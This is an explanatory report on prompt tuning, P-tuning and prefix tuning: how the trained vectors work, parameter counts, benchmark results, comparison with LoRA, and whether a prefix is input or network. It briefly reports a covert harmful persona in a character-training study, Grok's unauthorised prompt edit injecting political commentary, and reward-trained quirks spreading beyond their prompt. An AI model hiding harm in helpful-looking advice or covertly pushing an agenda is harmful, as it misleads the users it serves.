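# Prompt tuning and prefix tuning: instruction given to a model or disposition trained into it

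## Context, weights and the question between them

Prompt tuning and prefix tuning adapt a large language model to a task without changing the model itself. An engineer trains a short series of vectors (lists of numbers) and places them ahead of the user's text, where a written instruction would normally go. Researchers developed these methods, and a close relative called P-tuning, around 2021, largely to save money, because one large model can serve many tasks, each with its own small file of vectors.

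Such a vector is hard to describe because it sits where an instruction would but is produced by training. Whether that matters depends on how a language model uses the text in its context and on what training changes.

### From text to prediction

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The network calculates with numbers, so it first replaces each token with a vector called an embedding and adds information about the token's position. An embedding has 12,288 numbers in GPT-3 and 4,096 in the much smaller Llama 3 8B, according to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026).

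The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 96 in GPT-3 and 32 in the Llama model. Each layer has two parts. One part processes each position separately. The other, attention, is the only place where one token can affect what the network computes for another. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design, the transformer, a whole network built around attention.

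Attention works by comparison. From the vector at each position the layer computes three new ones: a query, a key and a value. To update a given position, the layer compares that position's query with the keys of all the positions it can draw on, turns the results into fractions, and takes an average of the values in those proportions:

$$\text{output} = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

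Here $q$ is the query, $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the key and value at position $i$, and $d$ is the length of a key. The product $q \cdot k_i$ is large when the query and key point in the same direction. If three positions score 2, 1 and 0 after the division by $\sqrt{d}$, their shares of the attention are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the output is mostly the first position's value, with smaller contributions from the other two. Real layers run many such comparisons in parallel.

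The attention shares always add up to one, so any attention given to something new in the context is taken from the rest. The arithmetic works for any keys and values of the right length, whether or not they came from real words, and prefix tuning depends on this.

In a model that generates text, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Instructions usually go first so that everything after them can attend to them. The context is everything the network can attend to when it produces the next token, and the context slot is the part before the user's text.

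The running example is a model made to steer every conversation towards saving energy. Suppose the context slot holds the sentence "Whatever the user asks about, bring the conversation round to saving energy", and the user asks how to cook lentils. Mechanically, reading an instruction means only that, as the model generates its reply, queries from later positions match keys from the instruction's tokens and the corresponding values enter the average. Here, that makes advice about keeping the lid on and turning the gas down more probable.

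### What training changes

The network's weights are the list of embeddings, the tables that turn a vector into its query, key and value, and the numbers in the other part of each layer. They are the same for every text. The keys and values computed from a conversation about lentils are of no use once the conversation ends, but the weights that produced them are used unchanged for the next user.

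Training sets the weights. The network receives a piece of real text and predicts each token from the ones before it. A number called the loss measures the error, and it is higher when the network gave a lower probability to the token that actually came next. The loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. The gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over enormous amounts of text. Nobody chooses the value of a particular weight or writes down what it is for.

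Freezing a model means not updating its weights during training. The frozen network still computes its output, and the gradient still passes back through it. An engineer can therefore attach a new part to the model, calculate how that part should change to reduce the combined model's loss, and update only that part.

### Two ways to give a model a goal

The survey *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) describes two changes in how people use language models. From about 2017, the standard was to train a general model and then fine-tune it, which means training its weights further on a specific task. By 2021, many researchers had begun to leave the weights alone and describe the task in the input. Today's assistants depend on both methods, and either could produce the energy-saving model.

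The quick way to guide a model's behaviour is a system prompt, a text that the developer puts at the beginning of the input. It takes a minute to write and works through attention. If the developer deletes it, it has no effect on the next conversation.

Something close to the running example happened in May 2025. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began turning conversations about baseball, video games and the renaming of a streaming service into commentary on alleged violence against white farmers in South Africa. xAI blamed an employee's unauthorised modification, which Arab News (2025) reported was made at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on a Wednesday. By Thursday the replies appeared to have stopped. The modification was apparently to the system prompt, since xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts and promising checks to prevent staff from altering the prompt without review.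 If training had put the fixation into the weights, it would have been much harder to remove in a day.

Fine-tuning is slower, because someone would have to collect several thousand conversations in which the assistant answers the question and then adds advice about insulation or standby power, and train the energy-saving model on them by gradient descent. This is the same procedure that built the model, but it uses far less data and usually counts the loss only on the assistant's replies. Afterwards the model brings up saving energy even with no instruction in its context.

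Two experiments offer evidence on how well fine-tuned personas last. In *EduPersona* (2025), a benchmark for simulated school pupils, three fine-tuned models kept their assigned personalities through a ten-turn English lesson after the explicit prompts had disappeared. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) compared prompting and fine-tuning more directly in *Open Character Training*. They gave three small open models eleven personas, including a sarcastic one, a loving one and one that hides harm in helpful-looking advice, sometimes by system prompt and sometimes by fine-tuning. They then told the models, in eight different wordings, to stop playing the persona, and used a trained classifier to predict the persona from each reply. The prompted personas often reverted to the ordinary helpful assistant, while the fine-tuned ones held best on average.

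The second test left the system prompt in place and contradicted it with a later instruction, so it doesn't quite test deletion. Most of these personas are also ways of speaking rather than goals. Still, both results fit the usual view that text in the context is easy to remove or override, while a change to the weights persists.

In practice, a habit trained under one prompt can persist without it. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI traced its models' fondness for metaphors about goblins and gremlins to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality had its own system prompt, and the reward that favoured creature words applied only when the prompt was present. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of goblins. Yet as the habit grew under the Nerdy prompt during training, it grew in nearly the same proportion without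 it. GPT-5.5, which never launched with that personality, had the habit too, apparently because its training data included replies from earlier models. OpenAI then added a line to the prompt in its coding tool, which suppressed the habit without removing it, and published a command for users who wanted to delete the line and restore the habit.

### A vector in the place of a sentence

Prompt tuning combines the two routes. A network receives a text prompt as a row of embeddings, and someone who writes a prompt can only choose from the embeddings the vocabulary supplies. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) remove that restriction in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*. They put a few extra vectors in front of the embedded input, freeze everything else, and train those vectors directly by gradient descent. For a model with 11 billion weights, a five-token prompt has 20,480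 trained numbers.

This method could also produce the energy-saving model. A developer would put twenty vectors in the context slot, run the frozen model on the same thousands of conversations used for fine-tuning, and adjust only the vectors to reduce the loss on the replies. Training would continue until conversations about lentils reliably ended with the cooker's gas consumption. No one would have written an instruction about energy. Removing the vectors would stop the steering at once, just as deleting a system prompt does.

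Lester and colleagues say that a soft prompt, their name for such a set of vectors, affects the frozen network in the same way as text placed before the input. They also treat its numbers as parameters, the usual word for weights, and train them accordingly. Both descriptions are accurate. When a model steers towards saving energy because of vectors like these, has it received an instruction, or has training given it a disposition? Or does the distinction not clearly apply here?

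In this report, an instruction is a communication that tells its recipient what to do and that the recipient can understand, follow or refuse. A disposition is a thing's standing tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. The standard example is fragility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the response a characteristic manifestation and the conditions stimulus conditions. A goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour tends towards across varied situations.

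The definition of a goal is deliberately minimal and does not imply that the system wants anything, but it may still suggest too much precision. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) examines attempts to detect goals from behaviour and from a network's internal states. It concludes that neither gives an objective measure, and that calling a system goal-directed only reports how well a certain formal model fits it. This matters little for the energy-saving model, because its conversations end up at energy whatever the topic, and describing it as having a goal predicts that well.

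### Four features that usually travel together

Trained context vectors raise the question of whether a chatbot is following an instruction or acting from a trained tendency, because several signs that normally point to the same answer point to different ones.

| | Sentence in a system prompt | Fine-tuning | Trained context vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the goal sits | Context slot | Weights | Context slot |
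| How it got there | Someone wrote it | Gradient descent on examples | Gradient descent on examples |
| Readable content | Yes | No | Not on its face |
| Whose goal it is, on the usual view | The author's | The model's | No usual view |

Even without soft prompts, whether a goal is in the context or the weights does not show whether a person wrote it. Xiao and Zhu describe programs that search for good text prompts by generating candidates, testing them, discarding the weak ones and varying the rest. The resulting prompt is ordinary text in the context, but no person wrote it. They also describe context distillation, in which one model answers with a full instruction and a second model learns to give the same answers with a shorter one. This trains the written instruction into the second model's weights. Maiya and colleagues did much the same in the first stage of their fine-tuning, where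 a student model with no description of the persona learned to answer like a teacher model that had one in its system prompt.

A goal can also be placed somewhere other than the context slot or the weights. In 2024 Anthropic found a pattern of activity inside its model Claude that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and amplified it. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes a model that then brought up the bridge in most conversations. When a user asked how to spend ten dollars, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Anthropic had altered the network's activity directly while the model ran, and stressed that this was neither a system prompt nor fine-tuning in the traditional sense.

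The methods also differ in readability. Anyone who opens the system prompt can see that the model is supposed to talk about saving energy, and can object. The file of twenty vectors contains only numbers, so a reader has to run the model to learn what they do. Fine-tuned weights have the same problem, but the vectors are few and occupy positions where words would go, so it is at least natural to ask which words they resemble.

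Whose goal it is may be the hardest of the four to settle, even in the familiar cases. Grok's fixation came from an employee, and the company disowned it. The goblins came from a reward that OpenAI had set, though nobody there wanted goblins. Soft prompts complicate the question further, because one frozen model can serve many tasks in the same batch of requests, each with its own vectors in front. The same weights may be used at the same moment to steer one user towards a heat pump and to help another with a sonnet, with no mention of electricity. If the goal is the model's own, "the model" has to mean the frozen network together with the vectors. The goal may instead belong to whoever chose the training conversations, in which case that person has passed it on without putting it into words.

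## How prompt tuning, P-tuning and prefix tuning work

Suppose a developer builds the energy-saving model on Llama 3 8B, with twenty vectors in the context slot. Each vector has 4,096 numbers, so there are 81,920 numbers to train. One training example holds the question about lentils and a reply that ends with advice about turning the gas down. The frozen network processes the vectors, the question and the reply, and assigns a probability to each token of the reply. At first the probability of "gas" may be low, which raises the loss. The gradient passes back through all 32 layers, whose weights stay fixed, to the vectors. The developer uses it to adjust each number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then goes on to the next example.

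After thousands of training steps, the developer saves the vectors. At two bytes per number, the file is about 160 kilobytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the model. Prompt tuning, P-tuning and prefix tuning all follow this loop, but they differ in where the vectors enter the network and what produces them during training.

### Prompt tuning

Prompt tuning is the simplest version. The network's first step turns a text of $n$ tokens into a table $X$ with $n$ rows, one embedding to a row. Lester and colleagues put a second table $P$, with a few rows of the same width, on top of it and feed the joined table $[P;X]$ through the network as usual. They used T5, a Google model that reads its input with one stack of layers (the encoder) and writes its output with another (the decoder). Every task became a writing task, so the model answered even a true-or-false question by producing a word. If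 $Y$ is the correct output and $\theta$ stands for the frozen weights, training looks for

$$\hat{P} = \arg\max_{P} \sum_t \log p_\theta\big(y_t \mid [P;X],\, y_{<t}\big)$$

Each term is the log-probability of one correct token, given everything before it. The sum is the ordinary loss with its sign reversed. Training differs from fine-tuning only in that gradient descent updates $P$ and leaves $\theta$ fixed.

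The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the numbers, was 0.3, compared with 0.001 for fine-tuning the same models. Training ran for 30,000 steps of 32 examples each.

Lester and colleagues tried starting the vectors as random numbers, as the embeddings of common words, and as the embeddings of the words that count as answers in the task. Answer words worked best in the smaller models, but the choice made no difference in the model with 11 billion weights. Most models also needed more than one vector and gained little beyond twenty, while the largest did well with a single one.

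T5 also needed some preparation before it was frozen. It had learned to fill gaps in text, and every output in that training began with a special placeholder token. Fine-tuning easily removes this behavior, but Lester and colleagues suspected that a prompt alone would struggle to, because it can't adjust the decoder. They therefore first trained T5 for another 100,000 steps on ordinary text continuation, a tenth as many steps as its original training. Without this extra training, the mid-sized models never learned to produce a valid answer on many tasks and scored zero. The largest model performed well either way. At least in smaller models, then, behavior trained into the weights can persist even when a prompt is trained to override it.

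The server keeps one copy of the frozen model. For each task, it looks up the task's file and puts the vectors from that file in front of the embedded text.

### P-tuning

Researchers developed P-tuning because small changes in the wording of a prompt can greatly change a model's accuracy. *GPT Understands, Too* (Liu, Zheng et al., 2021) tested BERT, an early Google model that fills in blanks, on which country various places are in. When the prompt read "is located in which country or state?", BERT's first guess was right 20% of the time. Dropping "or state" raised this to 31%, and then adding "In" before the blank raised it to 51%. These jumps are hard to predict from the meaning of the words, so the researchers replaced the words with vectors and used gradient descent to find good values for them.

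The vectors stand where the words of a template would stand. In "The capital of Britain is ___", P-tuning keeps the embedding of "Britain" and the blank, and puts trainable vectors in place of the rest:

$$h_0, \ldots, h_i,\; e(x),\; h_{i+1}, \ldots, h_m,\; e(y)$$

Here $e(x)$ is the embedded input, $e(y)$ is the position of the answer, and the $h$'s are the trained vectors. Some of the trained vectors come after the user's text, which never happens in prompt tuning. For factual questions, Liu and colleagues put three vectors before the subject and three between the subject and the blank, and added three more at the end for models that read in both directions.

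Gradient descent adjusts a small extra network that produces these vectors, rather than the vectors themselves. After a model's original training, the embeddings of real words are scattered, and a random vector trained directly, in small steps, can get stuck near its starting point. The extra network also produces all the vectors together, because the words of a good prompt depend on one another and vectors trained separately may not. It consists of an LSTM, an older design that carries a running summary along a sequence, and two further layers. After training, the developer runs the network once, saves the vectors and discards the network.

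Some templates also keep a real token as an anchor. In a task that tests whether one sentence follows from another, a question mark after the second sentence affected the score a lot.

P-tuning leaves the model frozen in some experiments but not in others. The model was frozen on LAMA, a test of factual recall with about 34,000 facts. With P-tuning, the smaller BERT's top-ranked answer was correct 48.3% of the time, compared with 43.3% for the best automatic search for a text prompt. On a slightly smaller set of facts, a model with 11 billion weights scored 23.1% with handwritten prompts and 64.2% with P-tuning. The vectors were trained on other facts of the same kinds, so part of the gain may come from learning which answers are common.

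For the well-known results on SuperGLUE, a set of English comprehension tasks, Liu and colleagues instead trained the model's own weights together with the vectors. The 345-million-weight version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, averaged 75.6 this way, compared with 63.1 with plain fine-tuning. But fine-tuning with a handwritten prompt already gave 74.9, so the trained vectors account for 0.7 points of the 12.5-point gain. Because the model itself was fine-tuned, the scores are weak evidence of what vectors can do alone.

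### Prefix tuning

In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) observed that the right context can steer a model without changing its weights. For example, putting "Barack" before the next word makes "Obama" much more likely. They wanted a context that would make a model describe a data table or summarise an article. Written instructions failed with GPT-2 and Facebook's BART, although GPT-3 could follow them. They considered training input embeddings, as prompt tuning does, but these can affect the output only by passing through every layer in turn. Prefix tuning therefore sets trained vectors directly at each layer.

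This is possible because later positions use earlier ones only through their keys and values. A prefix supplies those keys and values ready-made. Let $h_i$ stand for all the keys and values at position $i$, from the first layer to the last, and $z_i$ for the token there. Then

$$h_i = \begin{cases} P[i] & \text{if } i \text{ is in the prefix} \\ \mathrm{LM}_\theta(z_i,\, h_{<i}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

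At prefix position $i$, which has no token or embedding, the network reads the numbers in row $i$ of the trained table instead of computing anything. After the prefix, it works normally, as if it had already processed some text and kept the results.

A soft prompt is more constrained, because the frozen network turns its vectors into keys and values. In a model like GPT-2, where each position attends only to itself and earlier ones, vectors at the front produce the same keys and values whatever the user writes. Such a soft prompt is equivalent to a fixed prefix, but only one that the frozen weights can produce from an input. In T5's encoder, every position attends to every other, so the network's internal representation of the soft prompt changes with the user's text. Lester and colleagues consider this an advantage over a fixed prefix.

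Li and Liang measured how much worse a model performs when only the input embeddings are trained instead of a full prefix. They trained GPT-2 to write restaurant descriptions from tables and scored the output with BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written text on a scale of 0 to 100. A full prefix scored 69.7, while training only the input embeddings scored 48.1 with one vector and about 62 with ten or twenty. Position mattered less, as trained keys and values placed between the table and the description, rather than before both, scored up to 67.9. The score was probably a little lower because keys and values in that position cannot influence how the model processes the table.

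Training the prefix directly was unstable and very sensitive to the learning rate and starting values. Li and Liang instead trained a smaller table, with 512 numbers for each position in the GPT-2 experiments, together with a feedforward network that expands each row into a full set of keys and values. This approach resembles the extra network in P-tuning. After training, they kept the keys and values and discarded the table and network.

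With few training examples, starting from the keys and values that the model computes for real words worked much better than starting from random numbers. Words related to the task, such as "summarization", did slightly better than unrelated words such as "elephant", which still beat random numbers. Most of the benefit therefore came from starting with activations like those the network normally produces, and only a little from the word's meaning.

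Li and Liang also suggested giving each user of a service a prefix trained only on that user's data, so that the service could remove a user by deleting one file.

### P-tuning v2

Despite its name, P-tuning v2 is closer to prefix tuning than to P-tuning. Li and Liang had used prefix tuning to generate text. In *P-Tuning v2*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2021) also put trained vectors at every layer, but applied them to language understanding. They describe the method as an optimised version of existing ideas and claim little conceptual novelty.

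Most of the changes in this version concern training. The extra feedforward network became optional, since it helped on some datasets and had no effect or did slight harm on others. Simple classification worked best with fewer than twenty positions, while tasks that label every word needed about a hundred. This version also replaces the written answer with a new output layer of a few thousand numbers, which trains along with the vectors, so part of what it learns is stored outside the context slot. The new layer made no significant difference to the scores.

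The team also varied which layers received vectors. With the same number of trained values, vectors in later layers always did better than vectors in earlier ones. On one task, vectors in only the last eight of BERT-large's 24 layers did almost as well as vectors in all of them. This supports Li and Liang's reason for going beyond the input layer, which was that vectors close to the output affect it more directly.

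| Method | What training adjusts | Where the vectors enter | What remains for use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tuning | The vectors | Input layer, ahead of the text | The vectors |
| P-tuning | An extra network that produces the vectors; on SuperGLUE, the model too | Input layer, around the text | The vectors, and the changed model if it was not frozen |
| Prefix tuning | A small table and an extra network that expands it | Every layer, as keys and values | The keys and values |
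| P-tuning v2 | The vectors, sometimes through an extra network, and a new output layer | Every layer, as keys and values | The keys and values, and the output layer |

### Counting the trained numbers

The number of trained numbers in a soft prompt is its length times the width of an embedding. In the largest T5, a prompt of five vectors with 4,096 numbers each has 20,480 trained numbers. The frozen model has 11,135,332,352 weights, about 540,000 times as many. Lester and colleagues normally used 100 vectors, or 409,600 numbers, which is still less than 0.004% of the model's size.

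For a prefix, the count also includes every layer, and a key and a value at each. The GPT-2 model with 345 million weights has 24 layers, and its keys and values have 1,024 numbers each. Li and Liang's restaurant prefix was five positions long:

$$5 \times 24 \times 2 \times 1{,}024 = 245{,}760$$

That is about 0.07% of the model, which they round to 0.1%. A soft prompt of the same length would have 5,120 numbers, one forty-eighth as many.

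Published counts of trained numbers can be misleading because some include the extra network that the developer later discards. *PEFT-Bench* (Belanec, Pecher and colleagues, 2025) lists 34.2 million for a 32-position prefix on Llama 3 8B, but the prefix contains only 2.1 million (32 positions in each of 32 layers, with a key and a value of 1,024 numbers each). It lists 53.1 million for P-tuning, but the 100 vectors that remain after training contain 409,600, the same as in prompt tuning.

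These counts are tiny compared with the model's, but they give a soft prompt far more capacity than a text prompt of the same length. Five tokens from T5's vocabulary of roughly 32,000 can carry at most about 75 bits. Five trained vectors take up 327,680 bits at two bytes a number, as much as a text of about 41,000 characters, though a trained prompt may not use all of that space.

Training only a few numbers still takes a lot of computation, because every step runs the whole frozen model forwards and passes the gradient back through it. On 22,000 examples, prefix tuning took Li and Liang 0.2 hours for each pass through the data, compared with 0.3 hours for fine-tuning. Training a 100-vector prompt for the largest T5 on one set of yes-or-no questions took nearly four hours on sixteen of Google's TPU chips. The larger savings are in storage and memory, since fine-tuning has to hold a gradient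 and some running averages for every weight it changes.

### What the first experiments found

In 2021 the main question was whether training so few numbers could match fine-tuning. On SuperGLUE, prompt tuning scored well below fine-tuning in small T5 models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew and closed at 11 billion weights. Training five prompts for each task and combining their answers by vote raised the average score from 90.5 to 91.3. Doing the same with fine-tuning would have required five copies of the model, at 42 gigabytes each.

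Prompt tuning also did far better than written prompts. A T5 model with under a billion weights and a soft prompt beat GPT-3, with 175 billion weights and a written prompt containing a few worked examples. But the soft prompt had trained on each task's full set of examples, up to 100,000, while GPT-3 had only as many as fit in its context. The comparison therefore reflects the amount of data as much as the difference between trained vectors and written words.

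The P-tuning v2 experiments showed the same dependence on size, and showed that training vectors at every layer removes it. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, a model with 355 million weights scored 86.9 with fine-tuning, 84.8 with vectors at every layer and 62.3 with vectors only at the input. At 10 billion weights, all three methods scored within 0.1 of each other. Input-only vectors fell furthest behind on SQuAD, where the model must find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage. The 355-million-weight model's F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, was 94.6 with fine-tuning, 94.4 with vectors at every layer and 12.0 with vectors only at the input.

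Prefix tuning matched fine-tuning on some tasks but not others. On the restaurant tables, GPT-2 scored 69.7 BLEU with a prefix and 68.2 with fine-tuning. Prefix tuning fell short on XSUM, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Fine-tuned BART scored 37.25 on ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that the output shares with a human summary. BART scored 36.05 with a prefix that had 2% as many numbers as the model, and 35.05 with a prefix that had 0.1% as many. Li and Liang suggest that long articles and the need to pick out the main point may explain the shortfall.

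On small datasets of 50 to 500 restaurant tables, prefix tuning beat fine-tuning by 2.9 BLEU on average and made up fewer details. For example, one table gave a coffee shop called The Eagle an average customer rating. Models fine-tuned on 100 or 200 examples wrote that the rating was low, while the prefix-tuned models reported it correctly.

Both research groups found signs that frozen models perform better than fine-tuned ones on unfamiliar material. Lester and colleagues trained on SQuAD and then tested on six other question sets without further training. On TextbookQA, whose questions come from school science books, prompt tuning scored 66.8 F1 and fine-tuning 54.3. The group suggests that a frozen model is less able to memorise the quirks of one dataset. But nearly all of the overall gain came from TextbookQA. On the other five sets, the differences ranged from 1.2 points in favour of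 prompt tuning to 1.8 against, and averaged almost exactly zero.

Li and Liang's evidence is a little broader. In one of their datasets, some subjects, such as athletes and politicians, were absent from the training data. On these subjects the smaller GPT-2 scored 45.6 BLEU with a prefix and 27.7 with fine-tuning. The gap was smaller in a larger GPT-2, which scored 47.7 with a prefix and 43.1 with fine-tuning. Adapters, which are small trained modules between the layers of a frozen model, did at least as well as the prefix in the smaller GPT-2, scoring 48.3. The benefit therefore seems to come from leaving the original weights alone rather than from putting the trained numbers in the context, though Li and Liang leave the cause open.

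### Beside LoRA in 2025 and 2026

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) has since largely replaced trained context vectors in practice. It freezes a table of weights $W$ and trains two thin tables, $A$ and $B$, whose product is added to it, so the network uses $W + AB^\top$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers, while two thin tables of width 16 hold 131,072 in total. After training, the developer can add the product into $W$ permanently, so the finished model has the same size and speed as the original.

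*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) gives this merging as a main reason for LoRA's success. A soft prompt or prefix takes up context while in use, and the server has to store its keys and values and compare every later query with the keys. But Li and Liang found a negligible effect on speed, so the overhead depends a good deal on the set-up. Li, Zhang and Giannakis also point out that prompts and prefixes do not directly change the part of each layer outside attention, where many researchers suspect factual knowledge is stored.

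LoRA is used far more than prompt tuning, P-tuning or prefix tuning. Hugging Face's *Beyond LoRA* (2026) looked at 20,834 descriptions of public models that named exactly one method for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, and 98.4% of them named LoRA. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) rates LoRA as standard, and prompt tuning and prefix tuning as niche. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025), a study of safety after fine-tuning, lists prompt tuning and P-tuning among four widely used methods. That is fair for research, where they are common points of comparison, but not for practice. A developer who wants an energy-saving model today would almost certainly write a system prompt or train a LoRA.

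Popularity is weak evidence of quality, as Hugging Face argues. LoRA came early and has the most tutorials. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, can load LoRA files but not files from the other methods, so LoRA may remain the most popular method partly because it already is.

The context methods do even worse in a direct comparison. Belanec and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with seven methods on 27 datasets covering comprehension, mathematics and programming. LoRA averaged 80.1, P-tuning 51.7, prompt tuning 50.0 and prefix tuning 45.9. The untrained model's scores average about 57, so all three context methods made it worse. They scored zero on several datasets, mostly because the model had started giving the same answer every time.

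If a method makes a model worse at the task it was trained on, the training probably didn't work properly. Belanec and colleagues used one learning rate, 0.00005, for every method and did little tuning of other settings. Lester and colleagues used 0.3 and searched no lower than 0.001. The two teams used different optimisers, so the rates are not strictly comparable, but a prompt that starts as a hundred random words and hardly changes during training would be little more than noise in front of the question. The low learning rate can't explain the result for prefix tuning, because Li and Liang used the same rate in most of their experiments. Belanec and colleagues conclude that these methods are harder to train and need separate settings for each dataset. That is a drawback for engineers, but it doesn't show how good a well-trained prompt can be.

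Three of the 27 datasets were a partial exception: GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that require several steps of reasoning, and two sets of programming tasks, Conala and APPS. Every method lowered the model's score on these datasets, but prompt tuning lowered it least. On GSM8K, the score fell from 79.2 to 73.6 with prompt tuning and to 69.1 with LoRA. On the programming tasks, the two methods scored within 1.2 points of each other.

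Researchers are still working on better versions. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) separates the prefix from the attention calculation and reports higher accuracy than LoRA on three classification datasets, with about as many trained values as the largest LoRA in the comparison. Such claims need some caution because, as Hugging Face notes, almost every new method beats LoRA in its inventors' own tests, where LoRA may be tuned less carefully. In Hugging Face's tests, scaling LoRA's contribution differently raised its score on school mathematics from 48.1% to 53.2%, a gain as large as many of those reported for new methods.

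Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Soft Prompt Tuning via Structural Evolution*, try to make training more reliable by studying how a soft prompt's vectors are arranged relative to one another. On school mathematics, the model became more accurate as this arrangement became simpler and more stable. They added a term to the loss that pushes the vectors towards such arrangements.

Trained context can also compress long prompts, a use that the benchmarks don't cover. Hugging Face's library includes a method for this called Cartridges, which trains a short set of keys and values to stand in for a long text. People can't read the resulting prefix as they could the original document.

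## Whether a prefix is an input or a part of the network

Lester and colleagues hold that an adapter changes the function a network applies to its input, while prompt tuning leaves the function fixed and adds to the input. On that view, the twenty energy-saving vectors are an input, just like the sentence they replace. Later the same year, He, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, rewrote the same operation as a small module attached to each attention layer. Described this way, the vectors are part of the network.

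Both descriptions are mathematically correct. A few lines of algebra lead from one to the other.

### One sum, two descriptions

Take a single query in a single attention head (one of the comparisons that a layer runs in parallel). Each position has a raw weight, which is the exponential of its match with the query, before attention divides by the total. Let the prefix positions have raw weights $u_i$ and values $p_i$. Let the content, meaning the ordinary text, have raw weights $w_j$ and values $v_j$. Write $Z_P$ for the sum of the $u_i$ and $Z_C$ for the sum of the $w_j$. The head then computes

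$$\text{output} = \frac{\sum_i u_i p_i + \sum_j w_j v_j}{Z_P + Z_C}$$

Attention to the prefix alone would give $A_P = \sum_i u_i p_i / Z_P$, and attention to the content alone would give $A_C = \sum_j w_j v_j / Z_C$. The top of the fraction is therefore $Z_P A_P + Z_C A_C$, and

$$\text{output} = (1-\lambda)\,A_C + \lambda\,A_P, \qquad \lambda = \frac{Z_P}{Z_P + Z_C}$$

The prefix share, λ, is the fraction of the query's attention that goes to the prefix. $A_C$ is what the head would produce from the same query and text without the prefix. The prefix moves that result a fraction λ of the way towards $A_P$.

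Suppose the content has two tokens with values 10 and 2 and raw weights 3 and 1. Without a prefix, the output is (3 × 10 + 1 × 2) / 4 = 8. A one-position prefix with value 6 and raw weight 4 would receive half the attention, so the output would be 7, halfway between 8 and 6.

| Raw weights of the content | Output without prefix | Raw weight of the prefix | λ | Output with prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
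| 3 and 1 | 8 | 4 | 0.5 | 7 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 3 and 1 | 8 | 1 | 0.2 | 7.6 |

A fixed edit to the head's output can't replace the prefix, because the prefix's effect on a given output also depends on how well the query matches the prefix. The rule "halve it and add 3" reproduces the prefix's effect in two cases, turning 8 into 7 and 4 into 5. But when the query matches the prefix less well, the prefix turns 8 into 7.6, and no rule that receives only the number 8 can return both 7 and 7.6.

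The prefix's share of attention can fall even when the query stays the same. If the text repeats each token four times, and we ignore position, the content's raw weights add up to 16 instead of 4. The content's average is still 8, but a prefix with raw weight 4 now gets only a fifth of the attention, and the output is again 7.6. Other things being equal, a prefix loses influence within a head as the text grows longer.

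He and colleagues' module therefore needs more information than an ordinary adapter does. An adapter takes a vector $h$ and replaces it with

$$h + f(h W_{\text{down}})\, W_{\text{up}}$$

where $W_{\text{down}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ are thin trained tables and $f$ is a simple nonlinear function. With $x$ for the layer's input and $W_q$ for the table that makes queries, a prefix with keys $P_k$ and values $P_v$ replaces the head's output $h$ with

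$$(1-\lambda)\,h + \lambda\,\text{softmax}(x W_q P_k^\top)\,P_v$$

The formulas for prefix tuning and an adapter have nearly the same form. The prefix's keys correspond to the adapter's first thin matrix, its values to the second, and the number of prefix positions to the adapter's width. Softmax turns the match scores between a query and the keys into shares of attention. With twenty positions, the prefix's contribution to a head is always some weighted average of the same twenty values.

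A prefix still differs from an adapter in several ways. An adapter only adds to the existing output, while a prefix also scales that output down. A typical adapter works from the output of the part it modifies, whereas a prefix works from the input. An adapter can be placed after either part of a layer, but a prefix modifies only attention, where it acts on each head separately. Because λ depends on $Z_C$, the size of the prefix's contribution depends on how strongly the rest of the text matches the query.

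Junxian He and colleagues used the comparison to design new methods. They moved features from one method to another, for example by building an adapter that runs alongside a layer as a prefix does. The best of these hybrids matched full fine-tuning on translation, summarisation and two kinds of language understanding task, with fewer trained parameters than earlier methods. That is a good reason for engineers to think of a prefix as a module, but it doesn't make Lester and colleagues wrong.

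The two sides disagree only because they are describing different functions. Lester et al. mean the function that takes the whole sequence, including the trained vectors, and training leaves that function unchanged. He et al. mean the function that takes only the user's text, and adding a prefix changes it.

The algebra is the same whether the keys and values are trained directly or computed by the frozen network from a written instruction such as "Whatever the user asks about, bring the conversation round to saving energy". So if the identity makes a trained prefix part of the network, it makes the written instruction part of the network too.

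### Any context as a change of weights

A stronger result converts context into a change to the network's existing weights. After attention, a layer processes each position separately, first multiplying the result of attention by a weight matrix $W$. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) asked in *Learning without training* whether a change to $W$ could replace part of the context.

Let $a$ be the attention output without that piece and $a'$ the output with it. The change $\Delta W$ has to satisfy $(W + \Delta W)\,a = W a'$. Many tables do. The smallest, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

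$$\Delta W = \frac{W (a' - a)\, a^\top}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

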